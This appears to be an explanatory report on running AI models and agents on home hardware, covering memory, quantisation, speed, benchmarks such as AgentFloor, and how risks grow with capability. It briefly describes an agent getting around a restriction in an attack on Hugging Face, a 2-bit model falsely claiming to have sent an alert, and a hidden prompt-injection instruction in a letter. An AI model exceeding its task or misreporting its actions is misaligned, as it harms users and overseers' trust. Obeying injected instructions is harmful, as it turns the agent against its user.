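# What AI models on consumer hardware cannot yet do, and how the risks of tool-using models grow with capability

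## Models that run at home, and what makes a model an agent

A local model is an AI model that anyone can download and run at usable speed on hardware a private person can buy, such as a laptop or a gaming PC. Most are language models, which take in text (and often images) and produce text. Many people use them as chatbots. In 2026 a growing number also connect them to tools, such as a web browser or the files on a disk, and let them work through a task on their own.

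The maker of a local model loses control of it once someone downloads it. A company that serves a model from its own data centre can read the traffic, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when a US export order barred it from serving the model to foreign nationals. The company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026) takes the episode from a letter by Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Krikorian argues that nobody can block a model that runs on one's own machine. He means this as a reason to use local models, but it is also the reason to ask what they can do. Everyone who keeps the file keeps the capabilities the model had on its release day, and a PC can run it without an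 internet connection, as Windows Central explains in a guide for beginners.

### Parameters, weights and the frontier

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Muse Glimmer, a model that Meta released in August 2026 for home computers, has a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens. The model uses the tokens it has received to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, appends it and repeats the computation. Each computation uses billions of stored numbers called parameters, whose values are set during training. Muse Glimmer has about 29.6 billion parameters. The full set of these values is commonly called the "weights". In practice, the weights are a large file, and anyone who has that file and a program to run it has the model.

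An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Open source in the strict sense requires more, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the recipe for its training data. The distinction matters little for risk, because a person can run a model, or retrain it on new examples, without knowing how its maker trained it.

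A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. On 1 September 2026, closed models, which people can use only through a company's servers, held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. Open-weight models held the next four. The lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and a local or open-weight model matching it.

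### Three classes of home computer

A computer's memory determines which models it can run at a reasonable speed (see the next section). Makers and hobbyists therefore shrink models by quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits and losing some accuracy. Muse Glimmer needs over 55 GB at full precision and under 20 GB at about 4 bits per weight, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026).

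An ordinary laptop with 8 to 16 GB of memory can hold models of up to about 8 billion parameters, such as Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B. Tom's Guide's *Ditch the data center*, written after two weeks of testing new laptops with local agents, finds models of this size fast on quick jobs but easily confused by complex ones. Help Net Security's *Llamafile, Mozilla's portable LLM runner, gets GPU support and a rebuilt core* (2026) mentions a much smaller model, a 1.6 GB version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. By the developers' own figure, it produces about eight tokens per second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer the size of a playing card.

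A graphics card with 24 to 32 GB of memory can run models of around 30 billion parameters, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which came out four days after Muse Glimmer. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta built the model for agent work on consumer hardware. It did so by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, in this case Meta's own Muse Spark. The paper calls 32 GB the practical ceiling for consumer hardware, which is true of gaming cards, since Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB, but less true of laptops.

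The third class consists of machines with up to 128 GB of memory shared between the processor and the graphics chip. Apple has sold such computers for years. By 2025 there were also Windows laptops with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip and up to 128 GB. Laptops with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip followed in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Spark devices are now officially on sale* lists 128 GB versions at roughly $5,100 to $7,000 and the cheapest 24 GB version at $2,599. In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX Spark AI mini-PC goes up for sale October 15* reported Nvidia's claim that the DGX Spark, a small desktop with 128 GB, holds models of up to 200 billion parameters at 4 bits.

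Most of the leading open-weight models fit none of these machines. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) names Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 as the strongest. The name Qwen 3.8 covers two very different models. One is the 27-billion-parameter model for a good gaming PC. Diario TI's *Alibaba abre Qwen3.8-27B para despliegues en infraestructura propia* also describes the other, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, these would fill about 1,200 GB, more than the 748 GB of memory in Nvidia's largest desktop computer, the DGX Station.

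The larger Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights, in this case 95 billion, for each token. A dense model, such as Muse Glimmer or the smaller Qwen, uses all its weights for every token. Using fewer weights saves computation, but all of them still have to be stored because the model may use different ones for the next token.

Headlines about open models catching up therefore may not apply to models that run at home. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese press account of a report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, gives a lag of two to five months, but that figure is for the leading open models, including very large ones. Mozilla sorted models by the hardware they need and found that the best one for a single server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, while the best one for a single graphics processor scored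 twenty-three points below the top. The single-processor category can include data-centre cards with far more memory than any gaming card.

### One errand, step by step

An agent is a model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. For example, someone might ask a local agent to find the letter from the dentist and put the appointment in the calendar.

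The harness, which is the software around the model, first assembles a text containing standing instructions, a description of each tool (search the files, read a file, add a calendar event) and the user's request. This text is the context, which is everything the model can take into account at once. From it the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names the search tool and supplies the word "dentist". The model only ever writes text, so the harness checks the format of the call, runs the search and adds the result, two file names, to the context.

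The model runs a second time, on the whole context with the file names at the end, and produces a call to read the newer file. The harness adds the letter to the context, with the appointment written as 03/11 at 9.40. On its third run, the model has to turn this into a calendar entry, which means deciding whether the dentist meant 3 November or 11 March. The calendar program will accept a call with the wrong month because the call is still well formed. Some harnesses pause before such a step and ask the user for approval. On the fourth run, the context contains a confirmation from the calendar, and the model writes an ordinary sentence to report that the appointment is in place. The harness then ends the loop because the output contains no further tool call.

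So an errand of a minute or two took four runs of the model and three tool calls, and each run depended on the ones before it. The context grew at every step. The computer keeps the processed context in memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid reprocessing it for each run. This cache takes up memory in addition to the weights. Qwen3.8-27B accepts a context of 262,144 tokens, and Muse Glimmer accepts at least 128,000. The model can no longer use anything that drops out of the context unless the harness has saved it. The Tom's Guide journalist has his agent keep notes about him in a folder of text files, which it can open in a later session.

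The same weights can serve as a chatbot in one program and as an agent in another, depending on the harness. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026) gives Mozilla's list of harness components, which includes tools, memory, the order of steps, permissions and logs of what the agent did. Permissions are a weak spot because, according to Mozilla, users approve agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time. When they do, the pause before the calendar entry does not protect them.

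OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two of the best-known agent programs for home use, are open-source and can work with a local model. Setting one up used to take some skill at the command line. IT-Online's *OEMs roll out Nvidia RTC Spark laptops* (2026) reports that Nvidia supplies guided installers for both with the RTX Spark laptops. LM Studio and Ollama are simpler programs that download a model and run it. Windows Central's writer had LM Studio working in about five minutes. The guide sets up a chat window with no tools and no loop, though the writer calls it a local agent.

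A local model runs on the user's own hardware, but that does not limit what an agent using it can reach. An agent with a web browser can access the internet. Tom's Guide tells its readers that their local AI is "completely isolated", but the same article lists a web browser among an agent's tools.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

To compare models on tasks longer than this errand, researchers use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from early 2026, has a 50% horizon of about twelve hours. This means that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about twelve hours, not that it runs for twelve hours.

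A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a 50% horizon is not a sharp cutoff. Mozilla reads too much into it when it compares closed and open models on METR's data and concludes, "Under eight hours either model does the job; past twelve, neither does." A model at its 50% horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, which is a poor record for something that works unattended. Its horizon at 80% success is always shorter.

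Time horizons measure capability, which is what a model can do when someone tells it to. Propensity is what a model tends to do without being told. An agent that can delete files is capable of emptying a folder, and its propensity is how likely it is to do so unprompted when the disk is full and its task needs space. Testers measure capability by setting the task and helping the model do its best, and propensity by setting a different task and watching what the model does. Capability limits the harm, since a model cannot do on its own initiative what it cannot do at all. With open weights, propensity can change after release because anyone with suitable hardware can retrain the model, and Meta published Muse Glimmer's full-precision weights partly to allow this.

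### Four meanings of "scale"

Arguments about whether AI becomes more dangerous with scale often go wrong because "scale" refers to several quantities, and in local models these do not all increase together.

People quote a model's parameter count more than any other figure. It determines how much memory the model needs, which matters for home use, but it is a poor guide to ability. Meta tested three models of nearly equal size on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks at a computer's command line. The smallest, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 60.7; Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, scored 51.7; and the largest, Gemma4-31B, scored 43.4. Meta had no reason to favor Alibaba's Qwen model, which makes the ranking easier to believe.

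Training compute is the amount of calculation that went into making the model. By a common rule of thumb it is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (for a mixture-of-experts model, those active per token) and D the number of training tokens. A small model can therefore absorb a great deal of compute if its maker feeds it enough text. Meta's developers planned their dense design around 550 tokens per parameter, which for 30 billion parameters comes to some 16 trillion tokens and roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Distillation muddies the figure further, since the rule leaves out the compute that went into the teacher.

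Measured capability is what tests show a model can do, expressed as benchmark scores or a time horizon. When people say that a risk grows with scale, they usually need this quantity, and parameters and compute are stand-ins for it. Measured capability can rise from one release to the next even if model size stays the same, so a computer bought last year may run a much more capable agent today.

The last quantity, and the hardest to know, is the number of copies in use. Developers have built more than 170,000 variants on Alibaba's Qwen models, according to 凤凰网科技, and Mozilla counted 942 million downloads of Qwen from Hugging Face by March 2026. Neither figure measures how many copies are running, because one person or automated system may download the same file many times, and a single download may end up on a hundred machines. The number of copies matters because a rare fault in a weak but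 popular agent can do more total damage than a frequent fault in a strong agent that hardly anyone runs.

### Three families of risk

An agent can make errors or be hijacked even if its user means no harm. An error may be as small as entering the wrong month in the calendar or as large as deleting a folder. Hijacking works through prompt injection, where someone tries to turn the agent against its user by hiding instructions in material it will read. If the dentist's letter had contained an instruction in white type to send the user's tax files to some address, that instruction would have entered the context along with the date, and the model would have had to recognise that it did not come from the user. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but users also give them more access, so the total harm could rise or fall.

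In deliberate misuse, the user wants to cause harm, for instance by breaking into other people's computers. A company that serves a model can refuse such a user or close the account. With a local model, the only obstacles are its trained refusals, which retraining can remove, and the limits of its capability.

The remaining family is harmful actions that nobody requested, where an agent goes beyond its task, for example by getting around a restriction. Such an action requires both the capability and the propensity. The best-known case so far, the attack on Hugging Face mentioned in Engadget's *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*, involved an unreleased, closed OpenAI model rather than a local one. OpenAI could shut its agents down. If a model on a home computer did the same, only the owner could stop it, and, as Tom's Guide suggests, the owner may be out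 for a walk while the agent works.

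## How memory and speed limit the model that fits on a home computer

A local model has to fit in the computer's memory, and the processor has to read the model's weights from that memory again for almost every token it generates. The amount of memory therefore limits the model's size, and the speed of the memory limits how fast the model can generate tokens.

### How much memory the weights need

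The size of the weights is

bytes = parameters × bits per weight / 8

because a byte has eight bits. A model with 27 billion parameters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, needs 27 billion × 16 / 8 = 54 GB at 16 bits, the precision at which makers usually publish their models. No gaming card can hold that. At 4 bits the same model needs 13.5 GB, which fits on a 24 GB card with room to spare.

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula gives. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, lists the 4-bit Qwen3.6-27B at 15 GB. Most of the difference comes from scales. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and stores a number for each group, called a scale, that stretches the 16 values to fit that group. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, and 27 billion weights at 4.5 bits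 take up about 15.2 GB. Software also keeps some weights at 6 or 8 bits where coarser rounding would do too much damage. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026), the 4-bit files were about 3.4 times smaller than the 16-bit originals, while the formula gives four times.

A model labeled "4-bit" can average more than 4 bits per weight. The language part of Meta's Muse Glimmer has about 27.8 billion parameters and takes up 55.7 GB at 16 bits. Meta's compressed version for 32 GB cards takes up 19.65 GB, or roughly 5.6 bits per weight. Meta split the weights into 418 pieces and chose a precision for each using EvoPress, a search method that tries many combinations of precisions and keeps the best. Only 51 pieces are stored at 4 bits, while 130 are stored at 5 bits and 237 at 6.

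### How much memory the context needs

The memory that the key-value cache needs depends on the model's design and the length of the context. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and Muse Glimmer has 52 of them. In each layer the model stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look back at it. Several "heads" do this looking back in parallel. The size of the cache is

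bytes = 2 × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × layers × tokens

where the 2 stands for the key and the value, and the head dimension is the length of each list. Muse Glimmer has 2 key-value heads with a head dimension of 128, and it stores each number in 2 bytes. One layer therefore needs 2 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 1,024 bytes, or 1 KB, per token. For a context of 128K tokens (131,072, to be exact) that makes 134 MB per layer.

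Only some layers keep the whole context. The others use a sliding window, which keeps only the latest 2,048 tokens, so each needs only about 2 MB. *Muse Glimmer 30B* gives two different ratios of these layers. Its text describes three sliding-window layers followed by one full-attention layer, which gives 13 full-attention layers out of 52. Its architecture table has two sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer, which gives 17. The text may be right, since 52 divides evenly by four but not by three. The cache takes roughly 2 GB either way, with 1.8 GB for 13 full-attention layers and 2.4 GB for 17.

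If all 52 layers kept 32 key-value heads over the full context, the cache would need 112 GB, twice as much as the uncompressed weights. Muse Glimmer's 32 attention heads share 2 sets of keys and values, which alone reduces the cache to 7 GB. Sliding windows shrink it further, but a sliding-window layer cannot directly access an instruction the user gave 5,000 tokens ago. Meta also tried to compress the cache with two variants of a simplified method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which stores keys and values in a joint form. Both variants did worse on tests with long contexts, and Meta dropped the idea.

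Muse Glimmer fits on a 32 GB card. Its compressed weights take 19.65 GB, a full cache takes about 2 GB, and a separate component for images, with 1.8 billion parameters, takes 3.6 GB at 16 bits. The total is about 25 GB, not counting the operating system and other programs. That is too much for a 24 GB card, so Meta made a smaller version for those cards.

### Why memory bandwidth limits the speed

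To produce a token, the processor has to calculate with every active weight, and it has to fetch the weights from memory first because its own on-chip storage is far too small to hold them. A data centre spreads this effort by fetching a weight once and using it for many users' requests. A home computer usually works for one person, so it goes through all the active weights for a single token. This sets a ceiling:

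tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver per second. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the bandwidth of Apple's fastest laptop chips rose from 400 GB per second (M3 Max, 2023) to 546 (M4 Max, 2024) and 614 (M5 Max, 2026), while the largest available memory stayed at 128 GB. The processor has to read the model's weights for each new token, so an M5 Max can run the 19.65 GB version of Muse Glimmer at no more than about 31 tokens per second. The processor also has to read the cache for each token, so an agent slows down as its context fills up. The article reports that recent Macs lose 30 to 50% of their speed once the context passes about 10,000 tokens.

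Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small draft model predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. The large model therefore reads its weights once for several tokens. The draft model that Meta supplies with Muse Glimmer predicts blocks of 16 tokens. The speedup depends on how many of the predicted tokens the large model accepts.

The formula also explains why mixture-of-experts models run fast on laptops with a lot of memory. A dense model with 70 billion parameters, such as Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B, reads about 40 GB per token at 4 bits. This limits an M4 Max to just under 14 tokens per second, and the article reports 8 to 12 in practice. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters and takes up 63 GB, but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token. The same laptop runs it at 40 to 60 tokens per second. It reads perhaps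 3 GB per token, which would allow about 180 tokens per second, so at this speed work that the formula leaves out takes up much of the time.

### What slow generation costs an agent

Ten tokens per second is tolerable in a chat, because people do not read much faster than that, but it is a serious handicap for an agent. Models now write out long reasoning before they answer or act, and in Meta's compression tests Muse Glimmer produced about 11,000 tokens per response on average. A response of that length takes about 18 minutes at 10 tokens per second and less than four minutes at 50. These delays add up over the steps of a task.

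Before a model can respond, it has to process its input, such as a letter or a web page. It can process the input tokens together, which is much faster per token than generating text, but tool results are often long. One programmer measured an input speed of 250 tokens per second for a large model on an M3 Max laptop. At that speed, a text of 11,700 tokens takes 47 seconds to process before the model produces its first word.

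A weak model on a slow machine usually takes longest on the attempts that fail. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, gave small Polish-language models weather tools and tasks that needed several tool calls. With a 7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, the median successful run took three steps and about 3,500 tokens, counting the context again at each step. The median failed run took eight steps and 12,300 tokens.

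### Dense or mixture-of-experts under a memory limit

Gaming cards have fast but scarce memory, which favors dense models, because a mixture-of-experts model's idle experts also take up memory. Before building Muse Glimmer, Meta trained three series of small models of increasing size, one dense and two mixture-of-experts (with one in eight or one in sixteen experts active), and extrapolated to the largest model of each type that would fit in 32 GB. The mixture-of-experts designs needed 2 to 2.5 times as much training compute as the dense design to predict text equally well.

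That result concerns Meta's training budget, but finished models from other companies follow a similar pattern. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports the scores in this table, which come from version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and apply to the uncompressed models.

| Model | Type | Active parameters | 4-bit file | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | dense | 27 billion | 15 GB | 46 |
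| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | mixture-of-experts | 3 billion | 19 GB | 43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | dense | 31 billion | 17 GB | 39 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | mixture-of-experts | 4 billion | 14 GB | 31 |

In the Qwen family, the dense model is smaller than the sparse one and scores three points higher, but generating each token requires reading about nine times as many weights. The dense model is a good choice for someone with a fast graphics card. Someone with a 128 GB laptop, which has plenty of memory but limited bandwidth, may well prefer the sparse model, because an agent running on it finishes in a fraction of the time.

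### What compression costs an agent

All of this relies on quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits and can reduce its ability. Meta tested Muse Glimmer on 15 tasks. The 16-bit original averaged 75.7%, the 19.65 GB version 75.6%, and the smaller version for 24 GB cards 74.8%. The compressed versions did not need noticeably longer responses. These are Meta's own figures for rather mild compression, and the average can hide a larger loss on a single task.

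Most tests by others also show that final scores hold up at 4 bits, but they find changes in how agents work. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models played customer-service agents in τ²-bench, a benchmark with a simulated customer and a set of tools. Google's Gemma-4-31B solved 66.7% of the telephone-support tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, a difference well within the noise. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these tools belonged to the customer, such as one that switches the phone to airplane mode. The 16-bit model made the same mistake with the same tools, but less often.

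The score stayed flat because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task and the model often recovered. When Jang and colleagues recounted the same runs and allowed only two failed calls, the 4-bit version fell 16.7 points behind the 16-bit one. They suggest that rounding adds a little noise to the model's calculations, which changes its choice of token only when two are nearly tied, so most of the new errors are ones the model was already close to making. This would explain why Qwen3.6-27B, which almost never named a wrong tool at 16 bits, did not get worse. It cannot be the full explanation, since a smaller Gemma model that did name wrong tools at 16 bits got only slightly worse.

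Only two of the ten combinations of model and task type showed a significant rise in errors, and only the Gemma one was large. None showed a significant rise at 8 bits. A simple change to the harness also reduced errors. When it responded to each failed call with a prompt to diagnose the error and a list of the available tools, the share of wrong tool names at 4 bits fell from 38.3% to 2.9%. Jang and colleagues warn that real tasks may be less forgiving than the benchmark because some actions are irreversible. That is a fair concern, but their data do not test it directly. The harness rejects a call to a tool that does not exist, so the call wastes only time. The harmful error is a valid call with the wrong content, like the calendar entry in the wrong month, and the study did not count those errors separately.

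Mehboob and colleagues saw a similar pattern in programming. They gave four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters competition problems and a tool for running their code. None lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy at 4 bits, though the largest fell from 13.9% to about 11%. With scores this low, the test could easily miss a real loss. At 16 bits, the smallest model solved 17 problems at the first attempt and 10 after running its code. With one of the two 4-bit methods, it solved none at the first attempt and 25 after running its code. The total was almost the same, but the 4-bit version depended on the tool to reveal its mistakes.

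According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), Dong and colleagues found in 2025 that 4-bit compression lowered performance by 1 to 3% on tool use and 10 to 15% on realistic applications. *SteerDistill* (2026), which proposes a method for training better compressed agents, examines turns where a compressed agent departed from a successful run of the uncompressed original, for instance by trying to read a file before entering its folder. Retrying alone produced a correct action in only 9.6% of these cases. Retries help much less when the agent has misunderstood the situation than when it has picked a wrong name from a list.

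Small score differences between compressed versions of a model are weak evidence that one is better. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compares how 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models cope when a tool temporarily fails. For one model and prompt, the 8-bit version scored 28.3 points higher. When the same runs were scored with a different level of strictness about output format, the 4-bit version scored 15 points higher.

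### Below three bits

Heavy compression lowers a model's scores. Prejzner tested three models of 7 to 11 billion parameters on 67 tasks, at six compression levels from 8 bits down to 2. Scores showed no steady decline from 8 bits to 3, but fell sharply for all three models between 3 bits and 2. The 11-billion model dropped from 71.6% of tasks to 4.5%, the 7-billion model from 46.3% to 14.9%, and the 8-billion model, which was weak to begin with, from 22.4% to 1.5%.

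In 37 of its 64 failures at 2 bits, the 11-billion-parameter model answered immediately, in the correct format, without calling any tool. It made up a temperature or a forecast, or falsely claimed to have sent an alert. In 15 cases it gave the temperature as 7.5 °C, which it had copied from an example sentence in its instructions. Such failures would be awkward in a home agent because a user who saw only the final answer would have no reason to doubt it.

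One researcher ran this study, using Polish prompts and small models, so the exact threshold may differ for other models. But the collapse is far too large to be noise, and it happened in models from two families.

### DeepSeek V4 Flash on a laptop

People nevertheless run a 2-bit model on laptops and report good results. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters, of which it uses 13 billion per token. At 4 bits it would need 142 GB, too much for a 128 GB machine. The creator of the Redis database, known online as antirez, wrote a program to run it and published an 80.8 GB version that averages about 2.3 bits per weight. He stored the experts that the model selects for each token, which make up most of the weights, at 2 bits, and the parts that every token passes through at 8 bits. He reports that this works extremely well and that 96 GB of memory is enough.

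This model might avoid the collapse that Prejzner found because of the uneven recipe, and a much larger model may also tolerate rounding better. But antirez based his verdict on his own experience, not a controlled test. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives V4 Flash a score of 47, the highest of any model that fits on a 128 GB MacBook, but that score is for the full-precision version in a data centre. The article estimates that ordinary 4-bit compression lowers a score by 1 to 3 points and that the 2-bit copy loses slightly more. If that is right, the laptop version scores no better than Qwen3.6-27B, which scores 46 at full precision and needs less than a fifth of the memory.

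V4 Flash does have an advantage in speed. *Antirez DS4 (DwarfStar 4)*, a web page about the program, gives antirez's measurements on an M3 Max laptop with 128 GB of memory. With its reasoning mode switched off, the model generated 27 tokens per second after a short prompt and 21 after a prompt of 11,709 tokens. The 15 GB Qwen model could theoretically reach at most 27 tokens per second on the same laptop without speculative decoding. At 21 tokens per second, V4 Flash would still take almost nine minutes to generate a response of 11,000 tokens.

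## Where small models fail, from single tool calls to long plans

A model that fits in memory and runs at a bearable speed may still fail to finish the task. Models small enough to run on home computers now handle a single tool call well. They become unreliable when one call depends on the result of another, and almost none completes a plan of eight or ten calls.

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of this decline. They cover 16,542 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and 16 open-weight models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters.

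### Thirty tasks in six tiers

AgentFloor has five tasks in each of six tiers, and each tier adds one new demand. In the lowest tier, the model follows instructions without any tools, and in the second it makes one tool call. The third tier has chains, where the result of one call goes into a second, and the fourth has branching tasks, where the model must choose its next action based on a result. In the fifth, the model combines several sources and recovers when they conflict. In the highest tier, it must keep to a set of constraints throughout a long plan, such as assembling a bundle of purchases in about eight calls.

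All the tasks use the same eight artificial tools, which perform actions such as searching for records, comparing them, checking a constraint or submitting a decision. The records are made up and are stored in the computer's memory, so the tests don't depend on websites that could change or break, and no model is likely to have seen the answers in training. A run passes only if the final answer is right, the model used the required sequence of tools, and it did nothing forbidden, such as naming a tool that does not exist or repeating an identical call.

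The main comparison is between GPT-5 and Gemma 4 26B, which fits on a good gaming graphics card and had the highest overall score of the open-weight models.

| Tier | Step limit | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, no tools | 1 | 100% | 80.0% |
| Single call | 2 | 100% | 97.8% |
| Chain of two calls | 4 | 73.3% | 82.2% |
| Branching | 6 | 53.3% | 51.1% |
| Several sources | 8 | 40.0% | 42.2% |
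| Long plan | 10 | 0% | 10.2% |
| All tasks | | 60.0% | 59.6% |

Overall, the two models are equivalent within a margin of ten points, which Karmakar and Chatterjee set before the analysis. This result slightly overstates Gemma's performance relative to GPT-5. All nine of GPT-5's failures in the lowest tier come from one task, an incident summary, where GPT-5 paraphrased the source in technical terms that the scoring program's keyword search did not recognize. Smaller models pass the same task, but this is weak evidence for Karmakar and Chatterjee's claim that the scoring is not to blame, because a keyword search favors models that copy the source's wording. If those nine runs counted as passes, GPT-5 would lead by about three points overall.

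The results for the middle tiers are inconclusive. Each tier has 45 pairs of runs, and for chains the 95% confidence interval ranges from Gemma scoring 24 points below GPT-5 to 7 points above it. Long plans are the only tier where GPT-5 has a clear lead, and even there it passed just five of 49 runs.

### Why branching is so hard

Karmakar and Chatterjee also asked how small a model can be and still be dependable. They count a model as reaching a success rate only if the lower end of its confidence interval reaches that rate. By this standard, a 3-billion-parameter model reaches 80% on single-call tasks. On chains, a 2-billion-parameter model reaches 70%, but no open-weight model reaches 80%. (One figure caption lists a 32-billion-parameter model as reaching 80%, but that model scored 72%.) On branching tasks, no model reaches 60%. Gemma 4 26B comes closest, with 59% over its full set of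 125 runs, followed by Ministral 3 8B with 56%.

Chains are probably easier than branching tasks because the model can choose both calls as soon as it reads the request, then copy a value from the first result into the second call. In a branching task, the model cannot know the second call in advance. It has to read the first result correctly and connect it with a condition that appeared earlier in the context. The calendar errand branches if, say, the agent should book the appointment only when the afternoon is free. Branching tasks also allow more steps, which creates more opportunities for error.

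Small size cannot fully explain the failures, because GPT-5 passed only 51% of its branching runs. Flaws in the tasks may be partly responsible. Each tier has five tasks, so one badly worded task that every model fails lowers every model's score in that tier by 20 points, and Karmakar and Chatterjee did not test people on the tasks for comparison.

The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow. Each small model attempted five wordings of each task five times, with no randomness in how it chose tokens. Most scores are exact multiples of 4%, as one would expect if all five attempts at a wording usually had the same result. Each score would then be based on 25 different prompts, not 125 independent runs.

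Parameter count explains little of the difference between these models' scores. Ministral 3 14B scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter version in every tier. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, passed 93% of single-call tasks but only 16% of chains, and Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect that an incompatible tool-call format caused the drop. Among the small models, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model did best at combining several sources, scoring 36%.

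### What helped, and what made things worse

Models with similar overall scores fail in different ways. In the long-plan tier, Gemma 4 26B ran out of steps in 41% of its runs, called tools that didn't exist in 36% and gave up early in the remaining 23%. GPT-5 never invented a tool, but it quit after at least two successful calls in 39% of its runs and after at most one call in another 24%.

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested whether four changes would fix these failures. The first was to add a sentence to the instructions requiring the model to call the submission tool. On the purchasing task, this took Ministral 3 8B from no passes in five runs to five in five. The model had already been making the right calls but had written its answer as ordinary text. The added sentence did not help four other models, which failed before they had anything to submit.

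Doubling the step limit raised GPT-5's passes on the purchasing task from one in nine to four in nine, but it helped hardly anywhere else. In the Qwen3 family, switching off written reasoning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on chains by 12 points, but lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 9 points and the 14-billion-parameter model's by 12.

The last change lowered the scores of all four models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested with it, by between 5 and 33 points, although it had seemed the most promising. Models were instructed to plan first, then carry out the plan, then submit. Ministral 3 8B had the largest drop. It followed the instruction not to call tools while planning and wrote a careful plan, but stopped without carrying it out.

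These experiments make a score of zero harder to interpret. The model may be unable to do the task, or it may just need one more sentence in its instructions. Someone running the model at home can try as many sentences as they like, but they can't count on finding one that works, since none of the changes helped every model.

AgentFloor stops at ten steps, far fewer than an agent would take in an afternoon of work. Its only frontier model dates from August 2025, so the results cannot show how far small models trail the best models of late 2026 on long plans. Both models in the main comparison fail nearly all the long plans, so that tier could not have shown a large gap anyway.

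### Are small models enough for most agent work?

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich et al., 2025), a position paper from Nvidia researchers, argues that small models are powerful enough for most of the calls an agent makes. It defines a small model as one that runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one person, and puts the limit in 2025 at roughly 10 billion parameters.

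Belcak and colleagues argue mainly that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a general model can do. The harness gives the model detailed instructions and requires output in one fixed format. A developer can log the calls to the model, collect some 10,000 to 100,000 examples and retrain a small model on them in a few hours of graphics-processor time. They estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters.

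The usual objection is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, however narrow the job. Belcak and colleagues reply that retraining can close the gap on a narrow job. They add that agents break complex problems into subtasks so simple that broader understanding helps little.

AgentFloor supports them on the simple subtasks, since models of 3 or 4 billion parameters passed most single-call tasks without retraining. But someone or something has to break the problem down first. In some agents, an ordinary program does this by fixing the order of the steps and calling the model to fill them in. In others, the model decides what to do next, which is the ability the branching and long-plan tiers test. The small models failed those tiers as released, and AgentFloor leaves open how much retraining would help.

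Belcak and colleagues anticipate the problem and recommend mixed systems, which use small models by default and call a large one sparingly. Their claim is about the share of calls small models can handle, but users care about finished tasks. An agent that needs ten calls, nine of them easy, still fails if a small model gets the tenth wrong. Small models could therefore handle 90% of calls yet complete few long tasks on their own. Mixed systems are also easier to control than fully local ones if the large model runs on a company's servers, because the company sees the difficult calls and can refuse them.

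### How small errors add up

Even a model that rarely makes mistakes will often fail a long task. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that the steps do not influence each other and that a single error ruins the task. The probability of getting through n steps is then p<sup>n</sup>. Solving for n gives the length at which the success rate has fallen to some level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

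| Success per step | Steps at 50% overall success | Steps at 80% overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
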